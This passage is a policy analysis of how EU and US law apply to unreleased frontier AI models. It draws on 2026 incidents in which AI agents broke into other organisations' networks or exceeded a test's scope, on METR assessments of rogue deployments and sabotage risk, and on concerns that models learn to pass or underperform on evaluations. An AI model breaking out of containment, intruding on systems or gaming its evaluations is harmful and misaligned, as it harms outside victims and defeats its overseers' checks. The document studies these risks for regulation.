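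Cybersecurity law, by contrast, places many duties on the victim. Under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, covered companies such as cloud providers must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. If M broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could therefore have to report within a day, while M's developer disputed whether it had to report at all. The developer could also face data protection claims if its agents copied personal data it had no right to hold.

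American prosecutors and regulators also have general powers. Sabin reported that in August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach, and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents. They did not first have to establish that OpenAI had deployed anything.

### Does the Product Liability Directive reach an unreleased model?

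The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if they were not careless, so a victim would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff should have noticed. But it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents.

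It would also not cover most future escapes by unreleased models, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That defence should succeed for a model that a laboratory in San Francisco has never released.

Internal use in Europe is less clear. The Directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, when the product was not already on the market. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If M's dates fell in 2027, the coding assistant that Dublin staff use from 1 June could therefore be in service three months before general release. The developer could reply that what escaped on 20 June was a different product, because it was M with test software around it and no safeguards. Under the Commission's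 guidelines on the AI Act, M is one model throughout its lifecycle, but that does not settle what counts as one product under the Directive.

Even when the Directive applies, only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive to recover the cost of its security breach, but a patient injured because M disabled a hospital's equipment might be able to claim compensation. Companies still have to rely mainly on negligence under national law, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

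### The Commission's enquiries

The European Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world. MLex described these requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

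Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of the Euronews article. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the AI Office's information requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

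A company can be fined for refusing one of these requests or giving misleading answers, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Fines for the incidents themselves are more doubtful. The intrusion into Hugging Face began 22 days before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, so OpenAI could object that a penalty was retroactive. A failure that continued after that date, such as inadequate risk assessment, would be easier to punish.

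Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines and cannot keep models off the European market. The Article 93 power would be little use against the prototype, which was never for sale and which OpenAI had already taken out of use.

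Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither, and a spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

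People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's most promising argument. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use, and the Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of testing Sol, a model already on the market, without having to prove that the prototype was ever on the market.

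## How the point of regulation changes testing

If the Commission fines a developer over careless testing, other developers may test more carefully or may test less, depending partly on what triggers the duties. Defenders of the exemption argue that duties on unfinished models would discourage testing. Critics of the present rules answer that duties triggered by release make developers test hurriedly and too late, and that duties triggered by bad results reward developers for not looking for them.

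### Would duties on unfinished models discourage testing?

Supporters of the exemption argue that testers learn most about dangerous abilities from unfinished versions and from versions without safeguards, which nobody would sell. If the law puts duties on those versions, every test takes more staff time or carries more legal risk. Companies would then probably test less, so a law meant to make AI safer could leave developers knowing less about their own models.

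Testers clearly need unsafe versions, but how much work legal duties add to the tests depends on the duty. Suppose M's developer plans 40 tests with safeguards off. If notifying the regulator takes two hours per test, the total is 80 hours, or two weeks of one employee's time. If each test instead needed a full assessment like the one for a finished high-risk product, at 60 working days each, the 40 assessments would take 2,400 working days, or about ten years of one person's work. The developer would probably send the notices and run all 40 tests, but it would cancel most of them if each one needed a full assessment.

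For a duty to discourage testing, cancelling a test must also reduce the developer's compliance work. It does if the duty applies to each test. But a duty to guard M's weights would apply from May whether the developer ran 40 tests or none, so it gives no reason to run fewer.

One case gives a little evidence of how testers respond to stricter containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cyber test that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard practice in its cyber tests. AISI has since changed that practice but continued testing, and it later published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

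This is only one institute, and it changed its own rule without any threat of a fine, so a company facing a legal duty might react differently. The change may also make some tests less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. But an escape can also delay a company's work. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. Preventing one such incident would justify a lot of the paperwork that a containment rule requires.

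### What a launch date does to testing

The argument against a release trigger is that a law requiring test results by the release date makes testing compete with the launch schedule. Each week of delay costs the developer revenue and gives its rivals time to catch up. Training often overruns, and testers can't finish the most important tests until they have something close to the final version. When the schedule slips, testing is the easiest part to shorten, because outsiders can't see how thorough it was.

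The best-known evidence is an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. Citing eight people familiar with the testing, the newspaper reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, after previously giving them months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

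OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation saves time on question sets, which a program can run overnight, but it helps less when a tester has to build new tools around a model and learn how to get the best work out of it. METR, which tested o3 before release, also wrote that it had done its testing in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software.

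Later figures for testing time are patchy. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluation reports with their dates, but not how long each test took. The reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are each dated the day OpenAI launched the model. This suggests that the launch date set the deadline, though it doesn't prove that METR rushed any of the reports. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the general launch, so a staged release may give outside testers slightly more time.

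When the Financial Times published its report, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply and California had not passed SB 53. Competition, not law, was shortening the tests. The report is good evidence that launch dates shorten testing, but only indirect evidence of how the timing of legal duties affects it. If a law only required another document before launch, companies would probably rush the document, whereas a minimum testing period might protect the testers' time.

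A launch date also gives a company a reason to finish its assessment, because it has to finish before it can release the model. Without a deadline, an assessment can be better but come much later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developer's intentions. They did not tie the report to a launch, and they put completeness ahead of speed. It came out on 28 October and covered models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. They didn't have to cut it short, but it could not have delayed the release of a model that customers already had.

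### Testing before release can still be too late

In a January 2025 essay on the dangers of unreleased models, METR argues against using the release date as the checkpoint for testing. A model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so a test just before release comes after much of the danger has begun.

Theft is the clearest example of a risk that begins before release. A developer can withdraw a model if customers misuse it, or cut off staff who do. But once a model exists, someone can steal its weights, even if nobody is using it and training has stopped. METR therefore regards training as less reversible than release. It compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which are subject to strict security long before anyone uses them.

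METR's essay recommends that developers test earlier and try to forecast a model's abilities before training it, so that they don't build one that their safeguards can't handle. They should also secure the weights and monitor what happens inside the company. They should publish how they decide whether to train larger models and how they deal with dangerous abilities, and whistleblowers should have much stronger protection. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers, but it objects to treating a model as safe until release.

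M's weights exist from 12 May. Staff use M for 92 days before general release, and for the first 30 of those days nobody outside the company has seen it. If the outside evaluator starts on 1 July and takes three weeks, as METR did with GPT-5, its results arrive on 22 July. By then the preview for 40 firms has been running for a week, and staff have been using M for 51 days. If the evaluator finds that M sometimes plants subtle faults in training code, the developer can still keep M from the general public, but it also has to check 51 days of code that M helped to write.

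Anthropic partly agrees with METR about where the danger lies. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

The "too late" objection is strong for theft, sabotage and loss of control, but fairly weak for misuse by the public. If M could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the risk would grow with the number of people who could use it, so general release would matter far more than staff use.

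Moving the checkpoint to the start of internal use would not remove deadline pressure either. Engineers who want the new model on 1 June would press for quick results in May, just as the sales team would in August. Companies would also resist giving outsiders information about unannounced products.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

METR's response since then has been to assess companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they are releasing. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI, first for each company as a whole and then for the industry.

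METR tried this between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' own agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

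No company was launching a product based on this result, which removed one reason to hurry. METR also acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have left without the public finding out, as long as it did so before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could redact that information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

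A developer that reports on a schedule uses what testers learned about one model as evidence about the next. This works if models improve gradually and the safeguards have some margin to spare, but it can fail for a model like M. Suppose M's developer reports every six months, following the example of Anthropic, which has published risk reports in February and August. Each report covers the models the developer has on 31 May or 30 November and takes a month to write. On 31 May, M is trained but nobody is using it for work. If the developer leaves M out of that report, M first appears in the report published on 30 December, after 212 days of staff use and four months of public release.

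Reporting every three months would bring the date forward only to the end of September, which is still after release. A regular report therefore has to cover the models a company expects to be using before the next report. Otherwise, a requirement to report at release would produce information sooner.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends risk reports, probably with redactions in the public version, over safety cases. One advantage is that a risk report can conclude that the danger is high, while a company that has to produce a safety case can only argue that its system is safe.

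### When a bad result triggers the duty

A law can avoid the problem of dates by making duties depend on what a test finds. This saves effort on harmless models. But if a bad result brings expensive duties and nothing requires the company to run the test, the company can avoid the duties by not running it. Arnold and Llerena make this point about reports that are due only when a company has done a risk assessment.

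Some invented figures show how strong the incentive could be. A test of M costs $200,000, and the developer values what it would learn at $1 million. The test has a 20% chance of producing a result that triggers duties costing $10 million. The test would be worth running without those duties, but they raise its expected cost to $2.2 million, so a developer that considered only the money would skip it.

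The developer could also run a weaker test. If the test caught the problem only a quarter as often, the expected cost of the duties would fall from $2 million to $500,000, and the developer could still say it had tested. A bare duty to test would therefore not be enough, which is why Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessment.

Real companies have other reasons to look. A dangerous fault that customers discover could cost far more than $10 million, and a court may be unsympathetic to a developer that chose not to check. So far there is no well-documented case of an AI company skipping a test to avoid a legal duty. (Such a case would also be hard to document, since the company would have no result to hide.)

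One episode from 2026 suggests the opposite. In August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search behind its July disclosure of three intrusions had missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion found in those tests, carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found no further cases of similar severity.

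Anthropic widened its search even though further findings could only embarrass it. But it had already admitted to three intrusions, and an outsider was about to read the transcripts, so it had less to gain from not searching than a company with a clean record would. The episode is evidence that outside scrutiny makes companies search more thoroughly, but weaker evidence that they search thoroughly without it.

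A developer can also avoid a duty by how it interprets a test result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for such automation since its previous risk report, and the update may well have been an improvement. But if legal duties depended on that threshold, the company would control both the test and the threshold that triggered its duties.

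The first account of an incident usually comes from the developer too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic told Congress its intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. If a reporting duty had applied only to misaligned behaviour, whether Anthropic had to report the intrusions would have depended on which explanation it adopted.

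Arnold and Llerena suggest further ways to make it easier for companies to be honest. Regulators could let companies pool and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. During an ongoing incident, the law could require only a simple notice, with the full report due later. They would also give regulators a narrow power to revise the details, since the most informative kinds of result will change.

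That power would be needed because a statute that set minimum requirements by listing today's tests could end up requiring tests that models have simply learned to pass. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

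### Who can get in before release

In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, independent research groups have no general legal right to test a model before its release. The three state laws require large developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can say so. The Illinois audits need not include any testing.

EU law comes closest. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do it, but a prototype may not legally be a general-purpose model until it is on the market. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to have qualified outside evaluators examine a model with systemic risk before they place it on the market. There are exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Even when no exception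 applies, the company chooses its evaluators, and nobody can demand to be chosen.

Government institutes also depend on developers' consent. The American centre's agreements with developers are still voluntary, and AISI tests unreleased models because developers let it. Both institutes get better access than most outsiders to versions with the safeguards off. But a developer that dislikes the results can decline the next test, and neither institute can stop a release.

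Private evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

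For a model like M, this could matter more than a longer test before launch. If evaluators were already inside the company on 1 June, the 30 days in which no outsider sees the model would disappear. They could also watch how staff use M and read its logs, which an evaluator with a July snapshot could not. In an earlier exercise that shows what inside access can reveal, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

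Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that access alone does not make a good evaluation. Evaluators also need expertise, tests that others can repeat, and independence. Independence is awkward for METR, which takes no payment for this work but receives access and free use of models from companies that can withdraw both.

### A review with no launch attached

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report are an example of assessment that isn't part of a release. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The most capable, "Model 2", was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It was available only inside the company, so there was no launch to prompt a system card.

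The report also covers events that don't naturally belong in a product's system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several, including one in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the part about models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public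 version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An explanation of why the risk is low is more useful than a pass or a fail. If the risk is low because the model has limited ability, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model, so a reader of the review knows to ask again soon.

The review conditions were less impressive, because the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, though it made small changes after the company's comments.

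Two more publications followed on 5 November, after METR had received much more private information. One was the review that raised the early warning threshold. The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, this is the assessment readers are least able to check, even though METR had the deepest access of any evaluator. METR used its right to disclose that the redactions had affected its findings.

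The reviews were also slow. The October review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. On the same timetable, METR's opinion of M would arrive 141 days after staff began using it and 49 days after general release. Nothing was on hold until the reviews were finished, so nobody had to rush, but a worse finding would not have stopped anything either.

Reviews like these can still change what a company does next. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. But METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to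 game the review.

### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tries to make a released model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, lose their account and even face a claim under hacking or copyright law. They have little legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind the states. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, reasoning that copyright was not the main obstacle for researchers, who faced others such as companies' control over accounts. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their released models responsibly.

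Before release, outsiders can test a model only with the developer's permission. The contract that grants access can also protect the tester from the developer, but the tester usually lacks the freedom to publish, as Anthropic's veto over the October review shows. Whistleblower law may not help either. California's law protects certain employees of the developer, and a METR evaluator working in Anthropic's office is probably not one of them, even with access similar to an employee's.

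A contract with the developer also can't stop third parties from suing a tester. Anthropic cooperated when AISI tested Mythos 5, but the people and organisations the model affected had not agreed to anything. If an evaluator's copy of M broke into a hospital on 5 July, the hospital could sue the evaluator whatever the developer had promised.

Protecting good-faith testers from every such claim would leave the victim to bear the loss. But without any protection, small research groups might stop running the most dangerous tests, because one lawsuit could ruin them. A law could shield testers from legal action by developers and prosecutors while leaving them responsible for careless containment. Insurance, or a promise by the developer to cover testers' losses, would address part of the remaining liability.

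### Has testing changed since January 2026?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it should be possible to compare testing before and after. Simply counting reports, however, would misleadingly suggest that the law cut outside testing by more than three-quarters. METR lists nine evaluation reports dated 2025, six of them made in partnership with developers, and two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both made in partnership.

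The more likely explanation is that METR changed its method. In November 2025, before the law took effect, it announced that it would move from evaluating single models to evaluating whole companies, and much of its published work in 2026 covers whole companies. The list also includes only one evaluator and omits how long each test lasted, the figure most relevant to the argument about launch dates.

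Other changes in 2026 also have better explanations than SB 53. Anthropic's regular risk reports grew out of a pilot in October 2025 that the company described as practice for possible obligations under its own safety policy. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests after a test went wrong. METR got wider access after a summer of incidents and a pledge at the White House.

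SB 53's clearest visible effect is on the documents companies write. In a list reproduced by Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, the arrangement is what one would expect from a law that fines companies for breaking their own promises, because it keeps the promises about internal use in the document the state does not enforce. SB 53 may have had other effects inside companies, but the summaries of internal-use assessments go to a state office and not to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether those assessments have become more frequent or more thorough.

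Very little of the evidence for any of the four arguments is causal. The Financial Times relied on people describing one company at one time. METR's accounts are first-hand, but METR is a participant with its own proposals to promote. The discovery of Anthropic's fourth intrusion comes closest to showing cause and effect, because the company attributed it to preparations for an outside review, but it is a single case.

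A proper study would compare testing time before and after a law took effect, both at companies it covered and at similar companies it didn't. This is difficult for SB 53 because it applied to the leading American developers all at once. Chinese developers are the obvious comparison group, but METR's three reports on Chinese models in 2025 involved no cooperation from the developers, so the two groups already differed before the law took effect. New York's law and most of Illinois's start in January 2027, but they cover largely the same companies as SB 53. Researchers could at least measure the trend if developers published the dates when staff began using each model and when outside testing began and ended. For M, the first two dates would be 1 June and 1 July.

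## Ways to regulate unfinished systems

A rule for unfinished systems has to set both when a duty begins and what it requires. A developer might have to tell a regulator about a model, keep it away from outsiders or show that it is safe. These duties impose very different burdens, and the case for requiring each of them before release differs too. People debating the exemption often overlook these differences and assume that a model must carry either all the duties of a finished product or none.

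The designs also affect developers differently. Suppose three doctoral students train a small language model for their research with 1.2×10^20 operations, less than a millionth of the computation used for M. A rule that suits M's developer could take up much of the students' time without protecting anyone.

### Disclosing, containing and proving safety

Disclosure takes the least work of the three duties. M's developer knows what it is training and could tell a regulator in an afternoon. The case for an early notice is strong for a model like M, because a regulator can't use its other powers on a model it doesn't know about. Companies worry that details of their training methods will leak to competitors or spies. That worry justifies limiting what a notice contains and who reads it, but it doesn't justify keeping the model's existence from the regulator.

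Containment means guarding the weights against theft and keeping agents inside the test environment. For models that can break into computers, it is the duty with the strongest case before release. The objection that early duties would prevent useful tests is weak here, because a tester can strip M of every safeguard and still run it on a network with no route to the internet. Containment also protects strangers who never agreed to take part in the test.

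The case for requiring proof of safety is weakest during training and testing. Developers run tests to find out whether a model is safe, so requiring proof before they test would be circular. Nobody has a reliable method of proof either. METR's reviewers found Anthropic's August report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, even though no launch deadline had cut the work short.

The case for regulating an unfinished model is stronger once staff rely on it. Kwon and Casper argue that a system used internally should trigger the same safety and security requirements as a comparable system sold to customers. Under that rule, M's developer would have to decide before 1 June that the risks of staff use are acceptable. That decision would be a reasoned judgement, since no developer can currently offer much more.

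### Keeping the market trigger and clarifying it

The European Commission prefers to keep the law as it is. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission's position is that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly defended the Act as sufficient at a summit in Dublin in October, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

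Under this design, duties still begin when a model is placed on the market. The duties are those already in the Act, the AI Office checks compliance, and guidance would settle the unclear cases. The European Commission has promised guidance on the two research exemptions, with medical research as the main example. For M, guidance would be more useful if it covered whether staff use in June places the model on the market, whether the July preview does, and whether an agent's break-in at another company counts as part of an exempt test.

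Some lawyers already advise companies to be careful. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that a company can't assume the Act doesn't cover a model just because the model stays in-house. Guidance can't finally settle the matter, because it does not bind the courts. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released.

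Guidance places almost no burden on testers, and it would help the university lab. One published example of a research group posting its weights online could save the students legal fees. Guidance would do less to stop a determined developer, which could still limit staff use to offices outside Europe until release. Another weakness, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out, is that a company told to fix or withdraw a model can say that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

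In a November open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, accept the present rules but call for much tougher enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the organisations ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This point applies to every design below, because a regulator that can't check a company's answers gains little from choosing a better trigger for legal duties.

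### Amending the AI Act

The EU amended the Act shortly before the summer's incidents became public, and left the development exemption unchanged. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July, three days before OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face.

Several people have since called for changes, though mostly in general terms. Sergey Lagodinsky's call to update the Act depends on how broad the exemption turns out to be. Barry Scannell of William Fry went further, telling MLex it was "quite clear" that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models, particularly on cybersecurity. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants clearer rules and deterrent fines rather than bans on research. He also thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the resources and political support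 to use them. Axel Voss, another member of Parliament, has also criticised the Commission's enforcement.

Others want to change liability law instead. Lawmakers have asked the Commission to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October the Commission defended withdrawing it. Parliament is also divided. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who compared AI to a phone charger: if one explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative".

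One advantage of liability is that it applies once damage occurs, whether or not M is finished. It would also let the developer decide how to contain its tests. But it works only if the developer can pay and victims can prove what happened, which usually requires the developer's logs. Gori raises a further problem with the existing Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. An escaped agent seems to fit that description. Gori asks whether it should be enough that the provider did not want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent it.

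A narrow amendment to the AI Act could leave most development exempt and apply only the duties on security and incident reporting to models above the compute threshold. It would have to change Article 3(63) as well as Article 2(8), or unreleased research models would still fall outside the general-purpose category. The Commission would have to propose any amendment, and it says that none is needed.

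### What a system does, or how much computation it used

Legal duties could depend on what a system does rather than on whether it is on the market. Kwon and Casper suggest three functional triggers: whether the organisation relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They contrast these with mechanical triggers, such as a limit on computation.

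Functional triggers are well targeted but depend on company reports that regulators can't easily verify. Mechanical triggers are easier for regulators to check, but they may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

The functional triggers fit M well. Staff rely on its code from some point in June, it probably has access to private code from 1 June, and it runs without safeguards from 15 June. A company that wanted to avoid the triggers could describe the June coding as a trial, or divide the work among several models so that it did not seem to rely on any one model. An inspector would need access logs and interviews with engineers to prove otherwise.

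These triggers work badly for the university lab. A small research model usually has no safeguards, and the students may rely on it to sort the data for their next paper. Read literally, two of the three triggers could apply to a model that could do little harm.

Training compute, the mechanical trigger in current law, has the opposite strengths. M passes the EU threshold on 6 February, while the students' model uses about 1/83,000 of the threshold. An auditor can check compute against records of chips and cloud bills. But a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs and get much of its ability with less compute. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

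Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total computation a company spends running a model. The company could use the model freely up to the limit and would then have to meet its legal duties before continuing. Such a limit would be harder to game than a functional test, and it would restrict how long a model with inadequate security could stay in use.

For example, suppose M needs 10^12 operations to produce each token (a fragment of text about as long as a short word), each engineer's agents produce 10 million tokens a day, and the law sets the limit at 10^22 operations. Five hundred engineers would use 5×10^21 operations a day and reach the limit on 2 June. Five engineers would reach it after 200 days, on 17 December, long after general release. Yet five engineers whose agents can edit the training code may be more dangerous than 500 whose agents write web pages.

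Lawmakers would also need to decide whether reinforcement learning counts towards the limit, since a model generates enormous amounts of text during it. If it counts, M would probably pass the limit before any employee had used it. The students' model needs about 2×10^9 operations per token, so it would take nearly 1,400 years to reach the limit at one engineer's rate of use.

The two kinds of trigger work better together. Training compute could determine which developers might have duties, and reliance, access or missing safeguards could determine when each duty begins. M's developer would know from February that duties could apply to it and would have new ones in June, while the lab would have none. The combined triggers would still miss small specialised models with dangerous skills, for instance in biology, so a law would have to cover those separately.

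### Regular reports on the most capable models

A law could require regular reports on every model above a certain level of ability, released or not, instead of waiting for a particular use. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to move this way, from deployment towards models the public can't see. They expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, so the gap between what companies and governments know could widen.

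Kwon and Casper suggest abilities that could trigger an assessment: sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set limits, and advanced skills in biology or chemistry. They would also strengthen California's confidential summaries by requiring the underlying test data and methods, setting criteria for an adequate assessment, and specifying what happens when a report shows a high risk. For systems that change every day, they suggest keeping a continuous record of changes, which inspectors could examine.

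If reports were due at the end of each quarter, the regulator would learn on 30 June, two months before general release, about M's staff use and its first tests without safeguards. The developer could try to keep M below the level by training it to do badly on the relevant tests or by testing it with poor tools. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that companies may train models to pass evaluations, and that the right level is hard to choose and keep up to date.

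Somebody independent therefore has to check the results. The AI Office has begun to prepare for this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for another workshop, on "embedded" evaluations, which presumably resemble METR's work inside Anthropic.

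Parts of the industry support outside checks, at least in principle. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Meta has been more hostile to the EU's approach. When it refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

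A more specific objection is that regulating unfinished systems could expose trade secrets. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already protect such secrets, but doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and staff who understand the tests, and governments have few of either.

Reporting is a much heavier burden for small developers. If each report takes one person a month, four reports a year would take 11% of the students' combined working time, but only a small share of the working time at M's developer. Developers would have to run tests even to prove that a model falls below the level. A law could avoid this by presuming that models trained with little computation fall below it unless there is evidence to the contrary.

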